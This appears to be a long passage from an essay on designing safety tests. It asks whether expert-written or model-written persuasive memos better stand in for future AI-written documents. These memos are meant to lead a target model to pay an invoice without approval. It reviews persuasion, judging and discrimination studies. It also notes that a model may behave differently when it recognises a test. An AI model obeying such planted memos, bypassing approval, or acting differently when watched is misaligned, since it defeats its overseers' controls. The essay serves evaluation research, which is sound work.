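The choice of generator can matter as much as the choice between human-written and model-written tests. *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested models as referees in a role-playing game. The referee reads a description of the situation and a player's statement, then decides whether the action needs a dice roll. Some players only state what they want to do, while others claim special expertise, leave out the risk, or offer a plausible but irrelevant reason, such as that rough bricks make a wall easy to climb. The referee should ignore all of this and apply the rule, much as the target model should hold the invoice.

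GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each wrote 1,792 test items, which people with experience of the game reviewed and corrected. No human wrote items from scratch for comparison. The researchers tested 22 models as referees, which failed on an average of 17.0% of the items from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 2.1% of those from GPT-5.4. The failure rate on Claude's items was between these two.

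Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that stronger generators don't necessarily write harder inputs. GPT-5.4 wrote the easiest ones, but the study doesn't measure the three generators' general capability. Each generator also invented its own situations, which may partly explain the difference. When the player made only a plain statement, referees wrongly skipped a required roll in 6.7% of Gemini's situations and 0.3% of GPT's. The invoice tester can avoid this problem by giving the experts and every generator the same tasks.

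The gap is still a reason not to use one generator to represent everything current models can write. An expert's memos might affect the target model more than GPT-5.4's do, but much less than those of another company's model from the same year. A tester should therefore compare the expert with several generators and judge the lead against the strongest one on her chosen measure.

She probably doesn't need a special comparison with the target model's own family. Chen and colleagues found no sign that referees were systematically more or less vulnerable to text from their own family, after allowing for how hard each generator's items were and how robust each family was. This supports spreading the effort across companies, but the result covers only one game and three generators, so it doesn't rule out a same-family effect.

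### Comparisons with real experts

No known published study has had recognised experts and several recent model generations write the same safety test under equal conditions. The closest is OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), which reports that a general model roughly matched human red-teamers, people who look for ways to make models misbehave, and that a model trained for red-teaming found failures in far more scenarios.

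Outside safety, *CHIMERA* (2026) compares model-written reasoning problems with human-curated ones from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions. The researchers took 100 mathematics and 100 physics problems from each of three sources: the exam, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They grouped the problems into sets of three, one from each source, and shuffled the order. Two other models, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, ranked each set without knowing the sources. Both ranked the model-written problems higher than the exam's on average.

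The human writers here are much stronger than crowdworkers, and the blind design is close to what a tester of proxy inputs would want. But all the judges were models, each from the same company as one of the generators, and a judge can still favor a familiar style when the source is hidden. The judges also ranked the problems on clarity, whether they were well posed, and depth of reasoning. A problem can do well on all three and still be of a kind that the model that wrote it could produce by the thousand.

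## Blind judgement of expert and model writing

A comparison can be unfair even when the judges can't tell who wrote each text. Before comparing the philosopher's invoice memos with a generator's, the tester has to decide what to tell each side, what to show the judges and who the judges will be.

### What a fair comparison needs

The philosopher and the generator need the same brief. If the philosopher knows that the manager is away and that the contract has a late-payment penalty, the generator's prompt has to include both facts. Otherwise judges may reward him for having more information.

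Length and format should also match. In *Can LLMs Beat Humans in Debating?*, a 2024 test of a debating system, software transcribed the human debaters' speech. The debaters scored worst on language, possibly because of verbal tics and transcription errors. *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'* (Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem when comparing published translations of novels with a machine's. Both versions had the same content and averaged about 7,600 words, and the researchers made surface features such as quotation marks uniform. For the memos, setting a page limit in the brief is better than trimming the texts afterwards, which could remove a step in the argument.

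The order in which judges read the texts should be random, because it can affect the verdict. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) tested this with a model as judge. When the researchers swapped the order of the two texts, the judge's verdict on quality stayed the same in only 83.3% of cases.

Judges can also guess who wrote each text. Ferstler and colleagues' readers identified the machine translation in only 17 of 30 attempts, but they tended to prefer whichever version they believed was human. The tester should therefore ask her judges to guess the author after they have chosen, and check whether their guesses correlate with their preferences.

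The judges should know the field, and at least two of them should read each pair so that the tester can measure their agreement, again usually with kappa. If kappa is close to 0, a win rate near 50% may mean only that the judges can't tell which memo is better.

### Trained writers against prompted and fine-tuned models

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) provides an unusually careful comparison of models with skilled literary writers. The 28 writers came from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing. For each of 50 well-known authors, three of them wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in that author's style. They earned $75 per excerpt and had no time limit. The writers, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro all received the same brief, which contained twenty samples of the author's work, a description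 of the style and a detailed account of what the excerpt should contain.

The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then judged pairs of excerpts. Each pair had one human and one AI excerpt, in random order, and writers never judged their own work. Judges chose either the better-written excerpt or, when shown the original author's passage as well, the one closer to that author's style.

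In a second round, the researchers fine-tuned a separate GPT-4o model on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, leaving out the passages they had used to write the briefs. Trained readers had strongly preferred the human excerpts to those from the prompted models, but they preferred the fine-tuned models' excerpts to the human ones.

| Readers | Question | Prompted models: odds ratio (AI win rate) | Fine-tuned models: odds ratio (AI win rate) |
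|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Style | 0.16 (29%) | 8.16 (74%) |
| Trained writers | Quality | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| General readers | Style | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |
| General readers | Quality | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |

Each odds ratio divides the odds that a reader picks the AI excerpt by the odds that the reader picks the human one. If readers pick the AI excerpt in a share p of pairs, the two odds are p / (1 − p) and (1 − p) / p, so the ratio is (p / (1 − p))². A ratio of 8.16 means that the AI won 74% of the comparisons, not the 89% it would mean if 8.16 were simply the odds of an AI win. This formula reproduces the win rates that Chakrabarty and colleagues give for the fine-tuned models, and the table's win rates for the prompted models come from the same formula.

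On the Bradley-Terry scale, the AI's score for quality among trained readers rose by 1.33, from −1.02 to 0.31, or about two model generations at the pace of the earlier worked example. Fine-tuning may not account for the whole gain, because the first round averaged three models over 50 authors and the second used only GPT-4o and 30 authors. The final lead in quality is fairly small. The 95% interval for the odds ratio is 1.16 to 3.02, which corresponds to win rates of about 52% to 63%.

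*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), a follow-up, reports the result as majority verdicts of three expert judges per pair. The experts preferred the human excerpt in 82.7% of quality comparisons before fine-tuning and the AI's in 62.2% afterwards. It has the same number of writers, list of authors, number of pairs and ethics approval as the 2025 study, so it appears to be a second analysis of largely the same experiment and shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

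Majority voting also exaggerates a preference. If three judges decide independently and each prefers the human excerpt 73% of the time, the majority prefers it about 82% of the time. The effect is smaller when judges tend to agree, but the tester should still say whether her win rate is based on individual judgements or majority verdicts.

The philosopher's memos could likewise beat a prompted model in about three-quarters of comparisons and then lose to the same model after proper fine-tuning. Fine-tuning and generating text cost a median of $81 per author, so cost is a weak reason to skip that step. Each fine-tuned model contributed only one excerpt to the comparison, and choosing the best of several might have widened its lead.

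The choice of training text is less obvious. Chakrabarty and colleagues could train on the works of the author whose style the model had to match, but no memos by a future AI exist yet. If the tester trains the generator on the philosopher's own writing, she will learn whether it can imitate him after seeing his work. Training it on a broad collection of good legal argument would better test what current models can do without him. The brief in the literary study also supplied the content, so the results don't show whether the experts or the models would have come up with better ideas.

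### Debates against experienced debaters

Debate is closer to the philosopher's task, which also requires persuasion. In *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.1 405B, an open model that Meta released in 2024, took part in 100 debates against 20 experienced human debaters. Each debate had six turns, and five independent raters judged an anonymised version. The model had a win rate of 51.2% and ranked sixth among the 21 debaters by average performance score.

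The win rate is probably a share of the 500 individual verdicts, since 100 debates with one result each can't produce 51.2%. If all 500 verdicts were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 47% to 56%. Raters of the same debate probably agree more often than they would by chance, so the true uncertainty is larger. The model could be somewhat better or somewhat worse than its average opponent.

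Five people still ranked above the model, so a tester who hired one of them in 2024 might have had a lead over model-generated inputs, but hiring a typical member of the group would not have given her one. The model generally scored higher than people on presentation, such as clarity and confidence, but about the same on most substantive qualities, including evidence and originality.

Llama 3.1 is two years old, so its result is best read as a minimum for what models can do now. If each later generation gained 0.6 in log-odds, as in the worked example, two generations would raise the win rate from 51% to about 78%. The 0.6 figure is hypothetical, and the debates don't measure the real rate of improvement.

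*A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (Roush, Gonier and colleagues, November 2025) reports a much higher win rate, but on weaker evidence. Its system, DeepDebater, won 17 of 20 simulated rounds (85%). The human side contributed only an opening speech written in advance, so no person answered the system's arguments. A Gemini model decided who won. Even if all its verdicts were correct, the 95% interval for the win rate would run from about 62% to 97% because there were only 20 rounds.

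Roush and colleagues gave the same 20 transcripts to two other models, which put the system's win rate at 80% and 83%. The 83% is odd, because no whole number of wins in 20 rounds gives that rate. The three model judges may also share a preference for model-written argument. In a smaller test, five experienced debate coaches rated three of the system's arguments and three human ones without knowing the source. They gave the system's arguments 4.32 out of 5 for quality, against 3.65 for the human ones. Six arguments are too few to conclude much about either side, and Roush and colleagues call the evaluation preliminary.

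### Where people still win

Judges sometimes still prefer human writing to that of newer models. For *LitReview Arena*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 105 people with experience of writing AI papers and had them compare anonymised literature reviews on topics they knew. AI systems won 208 (23.0%) of the 904 comparisons with human drafts in which the judge picked a winner. The strongest system, GPT-5.2, had an overall rating 220 points below the human drafts, which implies a win rate of about 22% against them on the Elo scale used in chess.

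GPT-5.2's deficit varied greatly depending on which quality the judges rated. The model was only 29 points behind at supporting claims with citations, but 249 points behind at suggesting research directions. If the same is true of the invoice memos, the philosopher might keep his lead in finding new arguments long after models match him in supporting them. However, the systems were given only a one-line request to review a topic, so better elicitation might have narrowed the gap.

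Ferstler and colleagues put more effort into elicitation, with a translation system that used GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 in repeated rounds of drafting, review and revision. Fifteen avid readers compared the system's translations of 15 recent novels with the published human ones. After reading whole excerpts, they preferred the human version in 19 of 30 comparisons (63%), which is not statistically significant. When they compared short passages side by side, they preferred it in 522 of 772 (68%), which is significant. The two rates are close, so much of the difference in significance probably comes from the number of judgements.

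These studies show that experts can still beat recent models at literature reviews and translations, but the studies don't cover attempts to change what a model does.

### Judges who are weaker than the writers

A judge may not be able to recognise work that goes beyond what current models write. Suppose a judge identifies the better of two memos with probability q, whichever side wrote it. If the expert's memo really is better in a share p of pairs, the expert's expected win rate is

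w = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

With q = 0.6, an expert who is better in every pair wins only 60% of the time. With q = 0.5, the win rate is 50% whatever p is. If experts and models come out level, the test may have found the overtaking point, or the judges may be unable to see the difference.

Agreement between judges gives a rough estimate of q. If two judges are each right with probability q and make independent mistakes, they agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts who compared the same pair of AI-generated research reports agreed 58% of the time, which implies a q of about 0.70. Zhao and colleagues' experts agreed 86% of the time on overall usefulness, which implies a q of about 0.92.

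This estimate fails when judges make the same mistakes. Zhao and colleagues also tested models as judges. Two models agreed with each other on overall usefulness about 75% of the time, but the one compared with the experts agreed with them only about 61% of the time. That model rated the human drafts at 310 and GPT-5.2 at 2,490, which reverses the experts' ranking. Ferstler and colleagues found a similar reversal, with every automatic measure favouring the machine translation.

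Using a judge from a different company may not help. *AI-AI Bias* (2024) reported that models favour text written by models. A re-analysis, *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), found no detectable extra preference for a model's own writing. If models favour model-written text in general, a second company's judge will too. Zhao and colleagues had more success when they showed their judge examples of expert verdicts and passages from human drafts. The rank correlation between its ratings and the experts' rose from 0.47 to 0.79. But such a judge learns from the experts' taste, so it can't correct for what they overlook.

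People can also make mistakes that all favour one side. Chakrabarty and Dhillon compared the reasons that expert and lay judges gave for their choices. Lay judges often praised writing that flowed well or was easy to follow. One complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is known for very long sentences. Experts paid more attention to narrative voice and to how particular images or sentences worked, but one of the trained writers later admitted looking mainly for "readability". If the philosopher's best memo is harder to follow because its argument is new, judges like these could reject it even though the new argument is what puts it ahead.

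Reading a debate can help non-experts judge more accurately. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked non-experts to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, then had them read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Hearing from a single advocate, who might be defending either statement, did not improve it. Results for model judges were mixed. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall was not statistically significant.

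The tester could try this by giving her judges a short argument in favour of each memo. But Carro and colleagues' questions had right answers, and a debate may help less when judges are assessing the quality of an argument. The non-experts also remained wrong more than 40% of the time. With judges that accurate, an expert who wrote the better memo in every pair would win only 58% of the comparisons.

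### Testing the judges

The tester can check how much the judges limit her result by giving the same pairs to groups with different levels of expertise. If the expert writers' win rate rises with the judges' expertise, the less expert groups were probably missing something. If it levels off among the most skilled judges, she has more reason to trust it.

The literary study had two such groups, general readers and trained writers. When judging quality, general readers preferred the prompted models' writing in 57% of comparisons, and trained writers preferred it in 27%. A tester who had asked only general readers would have concluded that models already wrote better than the experts. After fine-tuning, the figures were 70% and 58%, so both groups preferred the models' writing, though general readers did so more often. Chakrabarty and Dhillon found no significant difference between the groups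 at this stage, but they had only 90 majority verdicts from each. The 2025 analysis used every individual judgement and found a clear difference in quality ratings.

Two groups of readers aren't enough to show whether the win rate has levelled off. The trained readers were also the writers, so we don't know whether more accomplished readers, such as prize-winning novelists or their editors, would still have preferred the fine-tuned model. Including them as a third group could have helped to answer that.

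For the invoice memos, the tester might use office staff, law graduates and philosophers of law. She should add some pairs for which she knows the right answer, such as a memo and a copy with one essential step of the argument removed. If a group picks the intact memo only half the time, she can learn very little from its verdicts on the other pairs. The share of these known pairs that each group gets right also estimates q more directly than agreement between judges does, although the real pairs may be harder.

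Blind comparison works best while experts are still ahead of models, because other specialists at the philosopher's level can usually follow his writing. Once models pass the best available judges, the known-answer pairs will no longer show whether those judges can follow the models' best arguments. The comparison may still show that experts have lost their lead, but it will be a poor measure of how far behind they are.

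## Experiments that measure what a text does

To learn how the philosopher's invoice memo affects the target model, the tester has to run the task. A judge in a blind comparison reads the memo beside a model-generated one and looks for the better argument, while the target model has only one memo among its files and a payment to process.

As in the pandemic studies, people's ratings of a message can be a poor guide to its effect on them. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) studied people discussing a motion with a model. Participants changed their stance after 50% of the model's messages that appealed to logic, but rated only 34% of such messages persuasive. One participant called a message persuasive but held their original view more firmly afterward.

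Those figures don't show that the messages caused the changes, because some people might have shifted just from thinking about the subject. Experimenters get around this by assigning readers to texts at random, so that only chance and the text itself can make the groups differ. They also give one group, the control, something irrelevant to read. The effect of a text is then

effect = average change after the text − average change after the control text

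If support for a policy rises by 14 points on a 100-point scale after a persuasive message and by 2 points after a control message about gardening, the persuasive message has an effect of 12 points. When the tester only wants the difference between two persuasive texts, the control cancels out. But without it, she can't tell whether both texts are powerful or neither has any effect.

### AI against increasingly skilled people

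*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. The researchers preregistered all four, publishing their plans before collecting data. The figures here come from the November 2026 revision of the paper, which was first released in June.

In the first three experiments, each participant rated a position on UK policy, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Software randomly assigned participants to an AI persuader, a human persuader, or a control conversation in which an AI discussed a neutral topic. Nobody told them whether their partner was human. The AI persuaders were recent models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In the first two experiments, they moved opinion 13.9 points further than the control did. The human persuaders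 competed for cash bonuses of up to £1,000, and each did worse on average than the AI.

| Human persuaders | Selection and preparation | AI's lead, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | Recruited online | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | Won a four-round online persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | Competed at world championships, then practised in the chat format | 4.6 |
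| Coached elite debaters | Also trained against the AI that had beaten them | 4.1 |

Skill helped, since elite debaters came 3.6 points closer to the AI than random laypeople did, but they still trailed it. So did experienced professionals. In the third experiment, the AI led by 5.9 points against 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had each held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

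Hiring the best individual might not have helped much. Five people ranked above an older model in the earlier debate study scored by raters, but Hackenburg and colleagues found no individual persuader who outperformed the AI. Each elite debater held only about 18 conversations, too few to score individuals precisely, but the estimated spread in ability within each group was small.

The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI, review their past results and see what the AI would have written at key moments. They improved by 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant (p = .20). This gain is larger than the difference between 4.6 and 4.1, probably because the researchers pooled the AI's conversations differently in different estimates. A p-value of .20 implies a 95% interval from about −0.5 to 2.5 points, so the coaching may have helped somewhat but probably closed much less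 than the whole gap.

### Holding the AI to human length and speed

The AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while elite debaters averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore included a version of the AI in the second experiment held to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Its lead over the coached debaters was 0.0 points.

Matching the length took some care, because the models followed word limits only loosely. The researchers set a new target each day:

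next target = (E − pM) / (1 − p)

E is the debaters' average length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of planned conversations completed. Suppose the debaters average 51 words and the model has averaged 60 over the first 40% of its conversations. The next target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6, or 45 words. This makes the averages match by the end, but individual messages can still be much longer or shorter than a debater's.

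The restriction cut the AI's factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. Participants were hardly any more likely to feel that their partner had lied when more of the claims were false. False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones, although a careful judge would mark down an argument full of them.

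The experiment supports the idea that the AI's lead comes mainly from the volume of information it gives, but doesn't prove it. The researchers restricted length and speed together, so we can't tell how much each mattered. They also didn't assign the number of claims at random, so conversations with more claims may differ in other ways. All the models in these experiments had instructions to persuade by giving information, so we can't infer much from the results about how well an AI would do with a different strategy.

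In the fourth experiment, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers, then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised money for that charity for seven years. The AI had instructions to explain what individual donations achieve. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

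The AI was thus more than three times as effective, but the ratio is uncertain because the 95% interval for the canvassers' effect runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence is much more certain, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants in the first three experiments after five to ten months, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. Neither had a detectable effect on new donations after about four and a half months. The immediate effect matters most for an invoice, because the model needs to be wrong only once. A lasting effect would matter more for a target model that carries memories from one task to the next.

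### What a length limit can hide

Requiring equal length would have hidden the AI's advantage in these experiments. The debaters and the AI performed equally well when length and speed were matched, but the debaters lost by about four points when the AI wrote as it normally does. Equal length is still a sensible rule when judges are choosing the better piece of writing.

A tester who limits both sides to two pages learns only whose two pages work better. The future AI that the philosopher's memo stands in for may have no such limit, and could fill the invoice files with forty pages of contract analysis, precedents and replies to objections. To learn whether the philosopher is ahead in real use, the tester also has to run the test with no length limit on the generator.

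The debaters' slowness matters less for memos. The debaters had to write each message during the conversation, and they couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. The philosopher can spend a month on his memo before the target model reads it. He would be at a disadvantage if the model could reply with objections and he had to answer within seconds, so people will probably stop being useful stand-ins sooner in live exchanges than in documents.

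The tester can add volume more easily than speed. She could pay ten people to write supporting documents, or have a generator expand the philosopher's argument into a full file. The expanded version would test his ideas at the length a machine can produce, but she would need to check that the extra pages hadn't obscured them.

An older experiment compared written messages, so typing speed didn't matter. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) showed 4,955 Americans messages on three political issues written by GPT-4 or by professional political consultants, and included a control group. Without instructions to imitate a party's supporters, GPT-4 beat the consultants by 3.0 points when arguing for a position and by 2.4 when arguing against one. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the result is old, but it shows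 that a model could already rival professionals at writing short political messages.

GPT-4's lead also depended heavily on the position it argued. Its messages against vaccine mandates were about 6 points ahead, but those in favor were only 1.5 points ahead, which was not significant. Telling GPT-4 to write like a supporter of the reader's party gave no significant overall advantage. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes many of the conflicting results in this field to differences in model version, task format and measure. A tester will probably see similar variation among her memos, with experts ahead on some arguments and behind on others.

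### Research ideas before and after anyone tried them

Two connected studies show how far a blind judgement can differ from a later outcome. In the first, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), 49 researchers in language technology each wrote a research proposal. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics, generating 4,000 rough ideas per topic and ranking those that weren't duplicates. A model then rewrote all the proposals in one style, and a researcher checked that the human ideas had kept their content.

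Blind expert reviewers rated the AI's ideas as more novel, at 5.64 out of 10 against 4.84 for the researchers' ideas. The overall scores, 4.85 for the AI and 4.68 for the researchers, were not significantly different. The AI's proposals were about a third longer, even in the common style. The researchers' ideas were probably not their best, since most of them came up with an idea on the spot, and on average they placed it at about the top 43% of their past ideas.

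*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) then tested what happened when researchers carried out the proposals. The study randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea within a topic they had chosen. Nineteen of the ideas came from experts and 24 from the AI. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper, without changing the central method. New expert reviewers scored the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from.

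| Score out of 10 | Expert ideas: before → after | AI ideas: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 |

The AI's ideas scored higher than the experts' on all four measures before execution and lower on all four after it. Their scores fell significantly more than the experts' on every measure. It is safe to conclude that the AI's lead disappeared, but less certain that the experts' ideas ended up ahead, because none of the differences after execution was significant when each idea counted once.

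Part of the fall may be regression to the mean. Ideas that score unusually well the first time tend to score lower the second time, whoever wrote them, and the 24 AI ideas started with an expected effectiveness of 6.00, while the AI ideas in the first study averaged about 5.5. But this would explain only about half a point of the nearly two-point fall.

A more important reason, judging from the reviewers' comments, is that before execution they often gave credit on the assumption that the method would work. Once there were results, they could see weak performance, missing comparisons and high costs. Overall scores before execution barely predicted those after it, with a correlation of −0.09 for the AI's ideas and 0.16 for the experts' ideas.

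The second set of scores was still a judgement, though a much better informed one, and the study covered only ideas for new ways to prompt a model. But invoice memos are similarly hard to judge, because the quality that matters depends on what happens when a model reads them. If AI-written memos also look better than they perform, a tester who relies on blind comparison could discard the expert memos that work best.

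People's judgements of a text sometimes match its effect on them. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI in their 2026 experiments, participants' ratings of its arguments fell along with its effect on their opinions. The tester can find out whether the same is true of her memos only by measuring both.

### Using the target model as the reader

The readers in all of these experiments were people, so the results don't show what would influence a target model. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) compared models with people on 3,016 pairs of replies from a Reddit forum where users ask others to challenge their views. One reply in each pair had changed the user's mind and the other had not. Eight models played the part of the user and judged each reply. They agreed only slightly with the real users, with a kappa between 0.08 and 0.18.

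Longer replies did better with both people and models. Replies that introduced new content did better with people but worse with models, so a tester who hires a philosopher for his original arguments may find that they work less well on models. However, the models were playing someone else when they reported whether a view would change, so the study doesn't show what would change a model's own actions.

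*AI-AI Bias* comes closer to measuring actions. Models had to recommend one of two products to a client, but both descriptions were of the same product, one written by a person and the other by a model. In the later version of the experiment, which *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* re-analysed, the models chose GPT-4's description 77% to 95% of the time, while human judges chose it 36% of the time. The models were older than today's, and choosing a product is very different from breaking a rule, but testers need this design because it changes the author while keeping the situation the same.

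For the invoice task, the tester would give every author the same scenario and compare how often the target model pays without approval after reading each memo. The rates in this example are invented:

| Memo in the invoice files | Payments without approval |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Unrelated memo of two pages | 3% |
| Philosopher's memo, two pages | 14% |
| Philosopher's memo, reworded by a model | 16% |
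| Generator's memo, two pages | 9% |
| Generator's memo, no length limit | 19% |

The unrelated memo is the control, because extra text might affect the model's behavior whatever its content. The philosopher's memo has an effect of 14 − 3 = 11 percentage points, and the generator's two-page memo has an effect of 6. The philosopher's memo therefore has the larger effect by 5 points at equal length, but the generator's is ahead by 5 when there is no length limit. The tester would also want an unrelated memo of matching length for the comparison without a limit, in case length alone makes the model less likely to follow the rule.

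If models prefer text written by models, the philosopher's memo may do worse because of its style. Rewording the memo while keeping its argument, as in the first study of research ideas, shows how much the style lowers its score. Here the reworded memo scores 2 points higher than the original.

This experiment has a large advantage over those with people because the tester can start a fresh copy of the target model for every run and put it in exactly the same situation with each memo. A person can't unread a message, so researchers studying people have to compare different groups. The tester also doesn't need to measure the model's attitudes beforehand or worry that participants will drop out.

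She needs to vary where the memo appears among the files. In the re-analysis, models picked the first text between 11% and 92% of the time, depending on the model and the texts. She should also decide in advance how to count runs in which the model neither pays nor holds the invoice. One model's preference for GPT-4's film summaries rose from 54% to 70% between repeats of the same comparison, while its invalid answers rose from 22 to 142.

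She needs about 630 independent runs with each author's memos to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 14% and 9%. Repeating the same thirty memos isn't enough, because results for the same memo are correlated, as they were in the blind comparisons. At the earlier correlation of 0.2, thirty memos give no more information than 150 independent runs, however often she repeats them, so she needs more memos. Using the same scenarios for every author helps, because differences between scenarios then largely cancel out.

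The re-analysis found the same limit when it calculated the chance of detecting a five-point preference by models for their own writing. With five models, increasing the trials per comparison from 200 to 3,000 raised that chance from 66% to 85%. Using eight models with 200 trials each raised it to 86%.

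## Telling the sources apart

The philosopher's invoice memos and the generator's might win equally often and affect the target model the same way, yet still be very different texts. A tester can measure the difference by checking how well a discriminator identifies each memo's source. She also needs to know whether the target model can distinguish her test from real work, because it may behave differently if it recognises a test.

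### The classifier two-sample test

Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, studied a simple way to check whether two samples come from the same source. The tester takes equal numbers of expert-written and model-written memos, labels each with its source, and randomly splits them into two parts. She uses one part to train a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into groups, and counts how many memos in the other part it labels correctly. If the experts and the generator write alike, the classifier can only guess, and its accuracy will be close to 50%.

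She has to test the classifier on unseen memos because a flexible classifier can memorise the ones it trained on. She should also keep memos about the same task on the same side of the split. Otherwise the classifier might learn from one example that the philosopher writes about late-payment penalties, and then mislabel the generator's memo on the same penalty.

The accuracy also shows how far apart the sources are. Let P(x) and Q(x) be the probabilities that the expert and the generator write a text x. The total variation distance between them, summed over all possible texts, is

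TV = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

It is 0 if the two sources are identical and 1 if no text could have come from both. The best possible classifier attributes each text to whichever source is more likely to have written it. With equal numbers from each source, its accuracy is

½ Σ max(P(x), Q(x)) = ½ Σ [(P(x) + Q(x))/2 + |P(x) − Q(x)|/2] = ½ + TV/2

The middle step works because the larger of two numbers is their average plus half their difference.

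No real classifier can do better than this, so an accuracy of a implies a distance of at least 2a − 1. An accuracy of 70%, for example, implies a distance of at least 0.4. Suppose the classifier attributes 75% of the philosopher's memos and 35% of the generator's to the philosopher. It is right about 75% of his memos and 65% of the generator's, an average of 70%. He then writes the kind of memo that this classifier attributes to him 40 percentage points more often than the generator does.

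When a newer generator rewrote Anthropic's safety questions, a classifier's accuracy at separating them from the human-written ones fell from 99% to 70%. If the test had equal numbers of both kinds, 70% accuracy still implies a total variation distance of at least 0.4 between them, which is not close to parity.

These minimums hold for the classifier's true accuracy, which the tester can only estimate. If it labels 42 of 60 memos correctly, the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from about 58% to 82%, so she can be confident only that the distance is at least 0.17.

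A typical proxy set is small for this purpose. If it has 30 memos from each source and half of them are used for training, only 30 remain for the test. The classifier has to label at least 20 of those correctly to rule out guessing at the 5% level. If its true accuracy is 60%, Lopez-Paz and Oquab's power formula gives only a 29% chance of detecting the difference between the sources. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 150 test memos.

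*Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) also says that these tests suit small data sets badly because they can't use the full sample to compute the result. The tester can partly get around this by rotating the split until every memo has been in the test part once. She would then repeat the whole procedure many times with randomly shuffled labels to learn what accuracy chance would produce. A simple classifier also helps because it needs fewer training memos, but it will miss subtler differences.

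### What a discriminator can't show

A classifier may separate the two sources perfectly using a feature unrelated to which memos are better. If the philosopher signed every memo with his initials, for example, the classifier could identify the source from the initials alone, and the distance between the sources would be 1.

Style alone is often enough to tell AI text from human text. Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026), in *Detecting the Machine*, built a detector from more than 60 measures, such as punctuation, readability, stock phrases and how much the text's predictability varies from sentence to sentence. None of them measures whether an answer is correct. They scored the detector by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen AI text gets a higher "AI" score than a randomly chosen human one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On answers from people and from ChatGPT, matched for length,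 it reached 0.9996.

The tester can look for such giveaways. Lopez-Paz and Oquab suggest inspecting the examples that the classifier labels most confidently and the features it relies on most. If the philosopher's initials explain the result, she can delete them and run the test again. She may have to do this several times, and any remaining difference could still come from another giveaway, such as his jokes.

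A classifier that fails to tell the two sources apart is even less informative. Lopez-Paz and Oquab compared several statistical tests on samples from two bell-shaped distributions with the same mean and spread but different peaks and tails. A classical test that compares average ranks did worst, because the average ranks were the same. Similarly, a classifier that only counts words can't distinguish a sound legal argument from the same argument with two steps swapped.

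A small enough distance between the philosopher and the generator would show that a proxy set is obsolete. If the true distance were 0.05, the generator would also write nearly everything he wrote, and about as often. But a classifier's accuracy gives only a minimum for the distance. Accuracy of 50% is compatible with any distance, so the tester can't use the classifier's failure to show that the philosopher has nothing to add.

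### Adding a direction

To tell whether the expert memos are ahead, the tester needs to know where they fall relative to the changes between model generations. One way is to replace the two-way classifier with a measure that puts the generations in order, though this is a suggestion and not an established method.

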